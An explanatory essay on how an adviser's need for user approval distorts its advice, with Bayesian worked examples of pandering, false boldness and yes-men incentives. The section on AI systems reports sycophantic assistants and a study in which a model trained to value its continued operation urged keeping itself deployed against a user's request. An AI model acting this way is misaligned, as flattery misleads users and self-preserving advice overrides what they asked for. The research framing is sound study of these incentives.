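# How Dependence on User Approval Distorts an Adviser's Recommendations

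## What does it mean for an adviser to be kept or replaced by the people it advises?

An adviser is a person or system that knows something its user does not and recommends an option on that basis. Doctors, financial planners, consultants and AI assistants are all advisers. Most of them depend on their users, who can stop paying or go elsewhere, so they have a reason to please as well as to be accurate. Economists treat this conflict as a principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party (the principal, here the user) relies on another (the agent, here the adviser) that is better informed and has its own interests.

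Suppose a café owner is choosing between two sites for a second branch, one on the high street and one by the railway station. She expects the high street to do better, but her adviser, which could be a consultant or a piece of software, has found that pedestrian counts and lease terms favour the station. The adviser's contract is up for renewal next week, months before a new café could open. When she decides whether to renew it, she will know whether the adviser's recommendation matched her own view, but not how it turned out.

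### The parts of the model

The owner's *prior* is what she believes before she hears any advice, say a 70 per cent chance that the high street is the better site. The high street is then the *popular option*, the one that looks best under the prior. (The term comes from models of elections, where the user is an electorate.) The adviser's *signal* is its private evidence about which option is best, here the pedestrian counts and lease terms. An adviser *panders* if it recommends the high street when its evidence favours the station. *Exaggeration* is the opposite fault, giving an answer further from the user's prior than the adviser's evidence warrants.

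The *retention rule* determines when the user keeps or replaces the adviser, and it may be her only way to influence the adviser. *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems* (Banks and Sundaram, 1998) studies a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived agents and can influence them only through this rule. She cannot commit in advance, so the rule must be one she would still want to follow when the time comes to decide. The café owner therefore cannot win candid advice by promising to keep the adviser no matter what it says, if next week she would rather switch. Under general conditions, the model has equilibria in which the principal keeps agents whose results exceed a cut-off and replaces the rest. She gains from replacing an agent only if the next one is likely to be better. The agents she keeps become less productive over time, but on average they still outperform untried ones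 because the cut-off has screened out weaker agents.

*Verification* means that the user learns, after receiving the advice, what the right answer was. It is often partial, and how much the user learns can depend on the advice itself. In Lukyanov's (2025) model in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, a user who takes the safe option learns nothing about the risky one, and the expert's reputation doesn't change. The café owner who opens on the high street, for example, will never see what a café at the station would have earned. Warnings can also limit what the user learns. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) examines this problem for an adviser who serves one worker after another. If a worker responds to a warning that a job is hard by taking every precaution, the job may go well whether or not the warning was right, so the outcome gives little evidence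 about the adviser.

### Bayes' rule

All these models assume that people revise beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends for reasoning from effects to causes, the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)].

Let H be "the station is the better site". The prior probability of H is 0.3. Suppose the adviser's analysis picks out the better site 80 per cent of the time, whichever site that is. Once the analysis has pointed to the station, the probability of H is

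0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Using odds is a faster way to get the same answer. The prior odds that the station is better are 3 to 7, and the evidence is four times as likely if it is (0.8 against 0.2), so the new odds are 12 to 7. An accurate adviser therefore recommends the station.

If the analysis is weaker and right only 60 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.39, and the accurate adviser recommends the high street even though its own analysis favours the alternative. An adviser that agrees with the user is therefore not necessarily pandering, and to tell whether it is, one has to know how good its evidence was.

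The user applies the same rule to the adviser. Its *reputation* is the probability she assigns to its being competent (or, in some models, unbiased). She can revise this probability before verifying the advice. If she thinks the high street is probably right, she must also think that an adviser who names the station is probably wrong, and incompetent advisers are wrong more often. Ordinary inference from her prior can therefore lead her to mark the adviser down for disagreeing, even if she isn't vain.

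### Career concerns

*Career concerns* are the effect that wanting a good reputation, and the work it brings, has on how someone behaves now. An adviser with no future business to win could ignore its reputation. The economist Bengt Holmström gave the idea of career concerns its standard form while examining Eugene Fama's conjecture that managers would work efficiently without an explicit incentive contract because they worry about their standing in the labour market.

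In Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Pay cannot depend on output in the same period, so employers pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce. Hard work therefore doesn't raise current pay, but it can raise the next wage, because employers see only total output and raise their estimate of talent when it is high. Employers foresee the extra effort and subtract it, so it doesn't mislead them. The manager still has to work as hard as they expect, because they would mistake less effort for less talent.

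The pressure weakens as evidence accumulates. If the employers' initial uncertainty about talent is as large as the luck in one period's output, the first result gets half the weight in their revised estimate, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh. Effort falls towards zero with these weights, but it persists if talent drifts, because employers then always have more to learn. Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions, including that the manager does not discount the future. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

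So far career concerns have made the manager do more of something useful, but they do harm in Holmström's second topic, the choice of investments, which is closer to advice. A manager privately sees how likely a project is to succeed if the manager is talented, then either proposes it or stays silent. Silence doesn't affect the manager's reputation, but a failed project damages it. The firm judges a failure against the typical proposed project, which is fairly good, so a manager whose project is barely worth doing expects to lose by proposing it. When these managers stay silent, the typical proposal gets better, so managers with the next-weakest projects stay silent too. In Holmström's example, this continues until no manager proposes anything, even though half the projects were worth undertaking.

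### Approval, outcome and comparison

What the user rewards depends on what she considers when deciding whether to keep or replace an adviser. She may keep one because she liked the advice, because the advice proved right, or because no rival seems better.

Users can approve of any answer immediately, even if no later event will show whether it was right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read recommendations from several AI advisers and then picked advisers for new tasks. Participants came to prefer advisers whose recommendations had matched their own values. This is a sensible way to choose an adviser on questions of value, but a user who chooses the same way on questions of fact is selecting for agreement.

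Judging by outcome looks like the obvious cure, but it matters whether the user sees the outcome alone or the advice as well. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, has an example that can be put in terms of a market that will rise or fall with equal chances. Half of all forecasters are good. A good one always recognises a coming rise but can only guess when a fall is coming; a bad one always guesses. Suppose forecasters report honestly, and the user sees both the forecast and the result. Her belief that the forecaster is good goes to 2/3 after a correct "rise", to 1/2 after a mistaken "rise" or a correct "fall", and to 0 after a mistaken "fall". "Rise" does at least as well whatever the market does, so a forecaster whose evidence points to a fall forecasts a rise anyway. Honest reporting collapses and the forecasts are right half the time. Now suppose she sees only whether the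 forecast came true. Her belief becomes 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, the forecaster does best by following the evidence, and the forecasts are right five times in eight. (The paper prints 2/5 in place of 1/3, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

The forecaster in this example conforms to what a *good* forecaster would probably say. The user has no favourite answer, since rise and fall are equally likely. Prat's remedy is to hide the agent's action and show only its consequence. An investment fund can do this, because its clients can look at returns without seeing the holdings. It is much harder for an adviser, because whoever acts on a recommendation has to hear it.

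When people compare advisers, one that makes the same mistake as all its rivals may lose nothing, but even an adviser that is usually right may be replaced by a better one. Comparison is also getting easier, because people now take a professional's recommendation on money, health or law and put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a professional who expects this and adjusts the recommendation to offset the AI's influence, perhaps without ever seeing the AI's answer. The more likely the client is to consult an AI, the more reason the professional has to adjust. The professional in this model does so to steer the client's decision, and contract renewal plays no part.

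### Advisers with a stake in the answer

A broker on commission also gives distorted advice. The commission is tied to a product, so the broker pushes every client towards that product, whatever the client already believes. A client who learns of the commission knows which way to correct. When an adviser depends on approval, the direction of the distortion varies with what the client believes. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) opens with two invented conversations about intermittent fasting. One user suggests that the science behind it is strong, the other that it is mostly a fad, and the assistant tells both that they are right, which no single product or payer would explain. Such agreement is an example of *sycophancy*, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports.

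The two distortions can occur together, but removing the first does not remove the second. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) separates them in a formal model. An adviser chooses between safe and risky advice, gains *g* if risky advice succeeds and loses *ℓ* if it fails. With confidence *c* in success, the expected material gain from risky advice is *cg* − (1 − *c*)*ℓ*. The paper sets these stakes in proportion to the user's own, so that the expected gain is zero at the confidence level where the user would be indifferent between the two options. At that level the adviser still prefers safe advice, for the same reason that Holmström's managers stayed silent. The market judges successes and failures against everyone who recommends the risky option, and an adviser at that level is less confident than most of them. The adviser therefore withholds some risky advice that would have benefited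 the user on average.

### What "incentive" means for an AI system

A consultant who panders to clients presumably wants to keep them, but it is less clear whether software that panders has a similar motive. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies principal-agent theory to AI systems and warns that the usual remedies, such as incentive design and monitoring, might not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale. Before considering remedies, we need to identify where the incentive is, and there are four candidates.

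The company that sells the assistant has a commercial interest in being kept. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the strategic actor is the company. Users gather evidence with each query and leave once they are convinced that the assistant is less reliable in their field than advertised. During training, the company can set how the model turns its assessment into an answer, though it cannot weigh each reply as it goes out. The person who reads the advice is not always the one who decides whether to renew. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a hypothetical engineer building a system that advises on pneumonia from X-rays. The engineer's standard of good advice might come from the doctors who use the system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that makes it.

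An AI adviser's incentives can also come from the reward used to train it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. If the reward includes users' thumbs-up ratings, and users rate agreement highly, the system has an incentive to agree, whatever the company intended. OpenAI partly blamed such ratings for a sycophantic update that it withdrew in 2025.

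Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, refine this definition. An incentive is *present* when a behaviour would improve measured performance, *revealed* when the learning method would produce that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the system behaves that way. In their example, a recommender system is scored on how well it predicts clicks, so it would score better if its least predictable users left. That incentive is present from the start, but a learning method that doesn't account for how recommendations change the future audience will not reveal it.

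Choosing among candidate versions of a system can lead it to act on such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. Without this selection step, learners passed a simple test by ignoring a way to make their future tasks easier. Learners often exploited it once selection was added, even though the measure of performance was the same. In a simulated news service, selection also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and releases the one users return to is also selecting, and can end up with a more agreeable assistant without directly rewarding agreement.

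None of this requires the machine to want anything. The remaining sense, in which the model anticipates that someone may replace it and acts to prevent that, is closer to a wish. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses systems of this kind, which choose actions by how much those actions help them to be selected and deployed. The essay uses "motivation" to predict behaviour and implies nothing about the internal mechanism. For *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers deliberately created such a case by training a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested it in 36 scenarios. In one, it served as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note with no sales pitch. The model recommended keeping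 itself available until the migration was over, citing the troubleshooting knowledge it had built up and the risks of a handover.

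## Why would an adviser recommend the popular option when its evidence favours another?

If a user marks advisers down for disagreeing with her, they have a reason to recommend the popular option even when their evidence favours another. In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of this incentive, in which a voter judges an elected executive who knows more about policy than she does. The voter corresponds to the user, and the executive to the adviser. Devdariani and Hirsch (2022) restate the model in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* before extending it, and the account below follows their version.

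### The model

The model has two periods. In each, one of two options is right, and the user initially thinks option A, the popular one, is probably right. A competent adviser always knows which option is right. A weak adviser has a signal that is sometimes wrong but more reliable than the user's prior, so following it would serve the user best. Each adviser knows whether it is competent or weak, unlike Holmström's managers, who did not know their own talent.

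In the first period the adviser sees its signal and picks an option. The user sees the choice and may or may not learn whether it was right. She then keeps the adviser or hires a replacement, whose competence is also uncertain. The second period repeats the first, and then the game ends. Nobody has a job to protect in the second period, so every adviser follows its evidence, and the user simply wants whoever is more likely to be competent. She keeps the adviser if its reputation is better than the replacement's. (In a related model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, officials differ in whether they share the voter's aims, and competence plays no part.)

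The adviser gets a payoff of 1 in any period in which it has the job and the chosen option is right, and 0 otherwise. It therefore benefits from the user doing well only while it is advising her. This is enough to keep a competent adviser honest, because recommending the popular option against its evidence to keep the job would trade the certainty of being right now for a chance to be right later. A weak adviser gives up less by pandering, because its evidence might be wrong anyway.

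Unlike an executive, who puts a policy into effect, an adviser can only recommend one. The comparison still holds as long as the user follows the advice, and the user in the example below has good reason to.

### Why agreement raises reputation

In a version of the café example with slightly different numbers, the owner gives the high street (option A) a 60 per cent chance of being the better site and the station (option B) 40 per cent. Half of all advisers are competent. The rest are weak, and their signals are right 70 per cent of the time. Any replacement she hires also has a 50 per cent chance of being competent.

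Suppose first that every adviser reports honestly. A competent one names the high street 60 per cent of the time, because that is how often it is the better site. A weak one names it when it is better and the signal is right, or when it is worse and the signal is wrong:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Competent advisers therefore name the high street slightly more often than weak ones do. If the owner hears "high street" and learns nothing more, the probability that her adviser is competent becomes

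0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.30 / 0.57 ≈ 0.526.

If she hears "station", her belief becomes 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.23) ≈ 0.465. Checking whether the advice was right moves her belief much further, because a competent adviser is never wrong, so a single mistake proves that the adviser is weak.

| What the owner has seen | Probability that the adviser is competent | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
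| High street, not verified | 0.526 | Keep |
| Station, not verified | 0.465 | Replace |
| Either site, verified as right | 0.588 | Keep |
| Either site, verified as wrong | 0 | Replace |

The owner can follow the advice and still think less of the adviser for giving it. When advisers are honest, a recommendation of the station is right 79 per cent of the time (0.68 / 0.86), so she should open there. She should also replace the adviser, because a new one is slightly more likely to be good. If she had no favourite at the start, both recommendations would leave the adviser's reputation at 0.5, and the adviser would have no reason to pander.

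### What the weak adviser does

Now take a weak adviser whose signal points to the station. The probability that the station really is better is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 14/23 ≈ 0.61.

The high street is better with probability 9/23, or about 0.39. Let *v* be the probability that the owner learns the right answer before she decides about the contract. Suppose for now that the adviser cares only about keeping the contract.

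If it names the station, it survives only if she checks and finds the advice right, which happens with probability *v* × 14/23. If it names the high street, it survives whenever she doesn't find out, and also when she does and the high street turns out to be better. The probability of that is (1 − *v*) + *v* × 9/23. Honesty is the better choice only if

*v* × 14/23 ≥ (1 − *v*) + *v* × 9/23, which simplifies to *v* ≥ 23/28 ≈ 0.82.

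So the owner would have to learn the truth more than four times in five. Being right more often than not doesn't protect the adviser, because the owner holds the two options to different standards. Shotts, whose research Snyder (2011) describes, calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Someone who makes the popular choice keeps the job unless the choice is proved wrong, but someone who makes the unpopular choice keeps it only if the choice is proved right.

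The threshold falls if the adviser also cares about being right, as it does in the original model. Suppose it values a correct recommendation in the next period at 90 per cent of one now. Keeping the job is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to a weak adviser, while pandering reduces its accuracy today by 14/23 − 9/23 = 5/23, or about 0.22. With no chance of verification, the adviser panders because 0.63 is greater than 0.22. But a 54 per cent chance of verification is enough to keep it honest, compared with 82 per cent for the adviser that cares only about the contract.

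### How the user responds

These calculations assume that the owner judges each recommendation as if all advisers were honest. If she realises that weak advisers pander, she will think less of an adviser that recommends the high street, which limits how much pandering can occur.

To find the limit, return to the adviser that cares only about its contract, with verification less likely than 0.82. Suppose weak advisers name the high street on a fraction *x* of the occasions when their signal favours the station. They then name the high street with probability 0.54 + 0.46*x*. If this is below 0.6, "high street" still suggests competence and pandering pays. If it is above 0.6, "high street" suggests weakness and pandering is a mistake. The two forces balance when

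0.54 + 0.46*x* = 0.6, so *x* = 3/23 ≈ 0.13.

Weak advisers pander on about 13 per cent of their station signals, and both recommendations leave reputation at exactly 0.5. The owner is then indifferent between keeping the adviser and replacing it, but the weak adviser will mix pandering with honest reports only if her choices make the two equally attractive. For example, if she has an even chance of learning the answer, she could keep every unchecked adviser who names the high street and about 78 per cent of those who name the station. The lower chance of being kept after naming the station then exactly offsets the higher chance of being proved right.

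Pandering lowers a weak adviser's accuracy only slightly, from 70 per cent to about 68.7 per cent. Station signals make up 46 per cent of the adviser's signals, and it panders on 3/23 of those, or 6 per cent of all cases. Each time it panders, its probability of being right is 5/23 lower.

A user who takes advice at face value does much worse. She treats "high street" as a good sign however often she hears it, so a weak adviser names the high street every time and is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than if she had followed her own prior. If the probability of verification, *v*, is below one half, even a competent adviser that cares only about its contract will tell her the same, because it keeps the contract with probability 1 − *v* by pandering and only *v* by naming the station. Without scepticism she can therefore lose the benefit of competent advisers too, so her scepticism matters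 more to the quality of the advice than one might expect from the difference between 60 and 70 per cent.

Once pandering has settled at 13 per cent, unverified advice no longer helps the sceptical user tell competent advisers from weak ones, yet pandering still makes the advice less accurate. She would be slightly better off if she could promise to ignore which site the adviser named and judge it only on verified results. But an adviser that believed this promise would report honestly, so recommending "high street" would again be a sign of competence, and she would have a reason to break the promise.

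Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe the same conflict in general terms. Being able to dismiss an agent can help a principal select better agents and give the current one a reason to serve her well. But the agent may look most competent by doing what she expects a competent agent to do, even when she would want something else if she knew everything the agent knows. They stress that this can happen when both sides are fully rational. On this account, learning about reasoning errors doesn't remove the problem if the user learns nothing more about outcomes.

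### When the pressure is strongest

The adviser in the example panders because its recommendation decides whether it keeps the job. Whether the recommendation has that effect depends on how good the replacement looks. Until someone verifies the advice, an honest adviser's reputation is either 0.526 or 0.465, depending on which option it recommends. If the replacement has only a 40 per cent chance of being competent, the owner keeps the adviser after either recommendation. If the replacement has a 55 per cent chance, she dismisses the adviser after either recommendation unless she learns that the advice was right. In both cases the adviser gains nothing by agreeing with her.

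Between those limits, pandering is worst when the adviser and the replacement are evenly matched. By the same calculation as before, the adviser panders on 13 per cent of station signals when the replacement's chance of being competent is 0.50, about 6 per cent when it is 0.48 and about 3 per cent when it is 0.52. In an interview for Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, Shotts applies this to elections. He worries about close races, because a politician who is far ahead can ignore public opinion and one who is far behind may gamble on being vindicated.

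Timing also matters. A newly elected leader can choose an unpopular policy and wait for voters to see that it works, as Shotts points out there, but the same choice just before an election will probably still look like a mistake on polling day. The café owner's adviser is like the leader about to face an election. The contract is up for renewal next week and the café won't open for months, so *v* is close to zero. If the renewal came a year after the opening, *v* could be above the threshold, even with the same adviser and owner.

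Better evidence also discourages pandering, but the effect is limited. An adviser with a stronger signal gives up more accuracy when it panders, yet it also values keeping the job more because it expects to be right more often later. With the same 60 per cent prior and 10 per cent discount on the future, a weak adviser that nobody will check resists pandering only if its signal is right more than about 95 per cent of the time.

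Shotts gives the example of Earl Warren, who faced a difficult re-election campaign as governor of California in 1950. Snyder recounts that Warren's opponent, James Roosevelt, had made an issue of Communist infiltration, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for the University of California's faculty. Warren's later writings, which Shotts cites, are unusually direct evidence that he had not sincerely changed his mind. They indicate that he knew the law went against the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

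### False boldness

The need for approval can also lead an executive to choose an unpopular policy when private evidence favours the popular one, which Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call "fake leadership". In an extension of their model, this can happen when the voter is more likely to learn the outcome of the unpopular policy than that of the popular one.

Suppose the café owner learns nothing about the station by opening on the high street, but opening at the station soon shows which site was better. Suppose also that the replacement has a 55 per cent chance of being competent, which is higher than the adviser's. If the adviser recommends the high street, its reputation rises only to 0.526, still below the replacement's 0.55, and it loses the contract. If it recommends the station and proves to be right, its reputation rises to 0.588 and it keeps the contract.

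A weak adviser whose signal favours the high street knows there is a 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.54 = 2/9 probability that the station is better. Honest advice would lead to certain dismissal, but naming the station gives the adviser a 22 per cent chance of keeping the contract, since its evidence may be wrong. If it cares only about the contract, it therefore names the station.

Again the owner's suspicion limits the distortion. As weak advisers stop naming the high street, those who still name it look more competent, and their reputation reaches 0.55 when weak advisers give false advice on one in eleven high-street signals. The owner is then willing to keep some advisers who name the high street, so weak advisers have no reason to be falsely bold more often. An adviser that also values being right, with the weights used above, wouldn't take the gamble. It would give up 5/9 in accuracy today (7/9 − 2/9)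 for a gain worth only 2/9 × 0.63 = 0.14. False boldness therefore requires a more desperate adviser than pandering does, or one with much poorer evidence.

Gersen and Stephenson use the broader term "posturing" for bold and risky action by an agent who believes the safe and conventional choice is probably better. Someone who sees only an unusual recommendation can't tell whether it comes from a confident expert or from an adviser with nothing to lose.

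### Users who pay to check

So far we have treated *v* as outside the user's control, but users often decide how hard to check a recommendation. The café owner, for example, could commission a second survey before the renewal date. Devdariani and Hirsch add this choice to the model by letting the user pay a fixed cost, after seeing the recommendation, to learn whether it was right.

The user will check a recommendation only if the result could change her mind about the adviser. She looks for a mistake if she intends to keep the adviser and for a success if she intends to replace it. She may therefore check one recommendation and not the other, and whether this helps depends on which one she checks and how good the adviser's evidence is.

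Checking helps in the original example, where the adviser and the replacement are evenly matched. The figures here are in units of the value of one correct recommendation, and the discount on the future is still 10 per cent. When advisers are honest, a check is worth about 0.014 to the owner after "high street", because it may expose a weak adviser, and about 0.019 after "station", because it may save a competent one. Devdariani and Hirsch describe the check after "station" as giving the adviser a chance to be "caught in the act of being good". If a check costs 0.01, the owner checks both recommendations, so the adviser can do no better than follow its evidence, and the 13 per cent pandering disappears.

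Checking only one of the two recommendations can be enough to keep an adviser honest. If the owner would otherwise keep anyone who recommends the high street and replace anyone who recommends the station, checking high-street recommendations makes pandering riskier, while checking station recommendations makes honesty more rewarding. With the numbers used here, either check works if the adviser's signal is right between about 71 and 95 per cent of the time. The adviser in the example is just below that range, at 70 per cent, and still panders some of the time.

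Being able to check recommendations does harm when the adviser would otherwise be safe from replacement. Suppose a replacement has only a 40 per cent chance of being competent. If the owner can't check, she keeps the adviser whatever it says, and it reports honestly. If she can check, replacing an adviser that she has caught in a mistake raises her expected accuracy next time by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 0.108 after discounting. Honest advisers are wrong in 10.5 per cent of their high-street recommendations and 20.9 per cent of their station ones, so a check is worth about 0.011 after a high-street recommendation and 0.023 after a station one.

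If a check costs 0.015, the owner at first has reason to check only station recommendations. A weak adviser with a station signal can then avoid the check by naming the high street, so it starts to pander. This makes high-street recommendations less reliable, until the owner finds it worth checking a few of those too. Weak advisers end up pandering on about 18 per cent of their station signals, and the owner checks every station recommendation and about 8 per cent of high-street ones. She gains about 0.002 from catching weak advisers but loses about 0.009 from worse advice, so she would have been better off without the option to check.

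An easier check would have helped the user, because if the effort of checking were below 0.011, she would check everything and the adviser would be honest. Above 0.023, she would check nothing and the adviser would also be honest. The problem arises between these values, where she treats the two recommendations differently, although near the lower end she still gains on balance. Devdariani and Hirsch conclude that making information easier to get can leave people worse off if it moves them from never looking to looking selectively. They find that the option to check can hurt the user only when she has a weak adviser with poor evidence.

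In their model, the user usually checks the unpopular recommendation more closely, a pattern that resembles the surprise-driven checking in Cheng and Reshidi's work on AI assistants. She does this even though panderers recommend the popular option, because a check is better at identifying competent advisers than panderers. A competent adviser who recommends the unpopular option is always right, while a panderer can be right by luck and escape detection.

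This kind of checking never produces false boldness. A weak adviser that is far behind needs the owner to check and find a success. She checks after the popular recommendation because she expects success more often there. An adviser that is far ahead wants to avoid being checked, and the popular recommendation is again safer because it makes her less likely to suspect a mistake. If the two are close enough for the recommendation to decide the matter, checking can at most encourage boldness by making survival depend on being right, and then the adviser should follow its evidence. The false boldness in the earlier example depended on the station revealing its results by itself, whether or not the owner thought them worth paying for.

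### Checks that can be wrong

All of this assumes that a check gives the correct answer. Ashworth and Shotts studied what happens when the check may be wrong, using the news media as an unbiased but fallible reviewer. Snyder reports that accurate commentary generally reduces pandering, but a politician who fears mistaken criticism of a good but unpopular policy may choose a bad but popular one.

In the café example, suppose that a reviewer judges each recommendation and is right 80 per cent of the time, and that a replacement adviser has a 35 per cent chance of being competent. Without the reviewer, the owner keeps the adviser after either recommendation. With the reviewer, criticism of a high-street recommendation lowers the adviser's reputation to 0.40, still above the replacement's 0.35. Criticism of a station recommendation lowers it to 0.29, and the owner replaces the adviser. A weak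 adviser whose evidence favours the station therefore faces a 43 per cent chance of being replaced if it reports honestly, but keeps its position if it panders by recommending the high street. It panders even if it also values being right, because the expected loss from being replaced, 0.43 × 0.63 = 0.27, is more than the 0.22 it gives up in accuracy.

Ashworth and Shotts also found that a reviewer who almost always sides with the incumbent can sometimes lead to better policy choices. If the reviewer criticises only when the evidence of a mistake is overwhelming, the incumbent can choose a good but unpopular policy with little fear of undeserved blame. On this view, an adviser needs a reviewer who is unlikely to wrongly criticise unpopular advice, and a stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better at that.

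### Outside shocks

Results can mislead a user even when she can see them without effort, because they depend on things the adviser didn't control. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) opens with the fall of Georgia's currency, the lari, against the dollar from late 2014. Many Georgians earned in lari and owed in dollars, and they turned against the government, though it could have done little to prevent the fall. The government might have foreseen it, however, and Devdariani asks how an official who can foresee such a shock will behave on an unrelated decision.

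The café owner sees her takings but can't tell how much they reflect the site and how much the local economy, which her adviser can forecast. In the model, takings are 1 for the right site or 0 for the wrong one, plus an economic shock between −1 and 1, with small shocks more likely than large ones. The adviser and the replacement are equally likely to be competent, and the owner again gives the high street a 60 per cent chance of being right. If advisers are honest, she should keep one who recommended the high street when takings are above 0.4, but one who recommended the station only when they are above 0.6.

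If an adviser foresees a mild boom, worth 0.5, the right site will bring in 1.5 and keep the adviser in the job. The wrong site will bring in 0.5, which is enough if the adviser recommended the high street, the popular option, but too little if they recommended the station. Recommending the high street therefore insures the adviser against a mistake. In a mild slump, worth −0.5, an adviser who recommends the wrong site is dismissed whichever site it is. The right site brings in 0.5, which is again enough only if the adviser recommended the high street. Devdariani calls pandering in this case a "gamble for resurrection", an attempt to survive that succeeds only if the adviser's evidence was wrong.

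When the shock is larger or smaller, the adviser does best by following its evidence. After a shock of 0.9, the owner keeps the adviser in a boom and dismisses it in a slump, whatever it recommended. After a shock of 0.1, the results are clear enough for her to see who was right. An adviser with accurate enough signals follows its evidence after any shock. With a 60 per cent prior, the threshold is about 72 per cent accuracy.

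The owner understands these incentives and responds by sometimes keeping and sometimes replacing advisers when the takings fall in the doubtful middle range. An adviser who can forecast the economy will pander less after some shocks than one who can't, because it knows when pandering would be pointless. But Devdariani finds that the adviser's foresight leaves the user worse off overall, even though the adviser knows something true about the world that she doesn't.

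## In which directions does the wish to look competent bend advice?

An adviser that wants to look competent gives the answer the user would expect from a competent adviser. If the user already favours one option and may never learn the outcome, the adviser usually recommends that option. But in other models, the same wish leads advisers to exaggerate, contradict the user or leave out useful detail. The direction depends mostly on what the user can observe and what the adviser knows about itself.

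### Agreement as evidence of quality

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) apply the idea to news outlets. They give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. Readers who think this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor information.

Suppose a reader gives cold fusion a 1 per cent chance of being real. Half of all newspapers are good and always right, and the rest are right 90 per cent of the time. A good paper reports success 1 per cent of the time. An ordinary paper does so 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8 per cent of the time, mostly by mistake. After reading of a success, the reader's probability that the paper is good falls from 50 per cent to

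0.01 / (0.01 + 0.108) ≈ 8.5 per cent.

A report of failure raises it only to 53 per cent. But an ordinary paper that drops the story isn't pandering, because with a prior this strong, its own best guess is still that the experiment failed. Gentzkow and Shapiro restrict their model to weaker priors, which one signal can outweigh.

If readers never learn the truth, slant settles where pandering did in the café example, at the point where neither answer is better for reputation. When the prior is *θ* and an ordinary outlet's signal is right with probability *π*, the share of unpopular signals that it misreports is

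(2*θ* − 1)(1 − *π*) / [*θ*(1 − *π*) + (1 − *θ*)*π*].

With the café owner's numbers, this gives the same 13 per cent as before, and with a 65 per cent prior it gives 20 per cent.

Unlike the café owner's adviser, the outlets earn more the better their reputation is, and no single decision ends the relationship. The pressure to pander therefore doesn't depend on having a closely matched rival, and verification counters it more easily. If the café adviser's payoff were proportional to its reputation, a 32 per cent chance of verification would keep it honest, compared with 82 per cent when it cares only about renewal. The lower chance is enough because an unpopular recommendation that nobody checks would damage its reputation far less than being proved wrong.

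Surveys fit this account of how people judge sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite one in which nearly 30 per cent of American conservatives, but fewer than 15 per cent of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. Such answers could reflect a taste for agreeable news, as psychologists often conclude, or they could come from readers who want only the truth, and surveys alone can't separate the two explanations. Evidence on feedback is more helpful, and it shows that local sports columnists, whose predictions readers can check within days, do not excessively favour the home team. Competition can also reduce slant, because a rival may expose it, but in the model this works only if the outlets have different owners.

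This kind of slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlet. If readers think good outlets are rare, an outlet would gain from a rule forcing it to report honestly, because readers would pay more for its news. Promising honesty wouldn't bring the same gain, because the outlet would still have a reason to slant its news once readers believed the promise.

### Guessing what the evaluator thinks

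Readers' priors are common knowledge in that model, but an employee often has to guess what the boss thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies workers whose supervisors evaluate them without an objective measure of performance. A supervisor who has looked into a question herself can compare a worker's report with her own information. Rewarding agreement makes some sense, because two people who have studied a question carefully will agree more often than they would by chance.

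Suppose the two café sites look equally good in advance. The owner has privately commissioned a survey that is right 70 per cent of the time, and she will pay her adviser a bonus if its recommendation matches the result. If the adviser analyses the sites, its recommendation is right 80 per cent of the time. It then earns the bonus with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, against 0.5 if it guesses, so the bonus encourages it to do the analysis.

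Now suppose the adviser picks up a hint that the owner's survey favoured the high street, and such hints are right 90 per cent of the time. Its own analysis favours the station. Taking all the evidence together, the station has a 67 per cent chance of being better, but there is an 85 per cent chance that the owner's survey favoured the high street. The adviser is therefore more likely to earn the bonus by naming the high street, and the owner hears her own opinion repeated instead of the second opinion she wanted. She had no favourite before her survey, so the pull comes from her private information rather than from the public prior.

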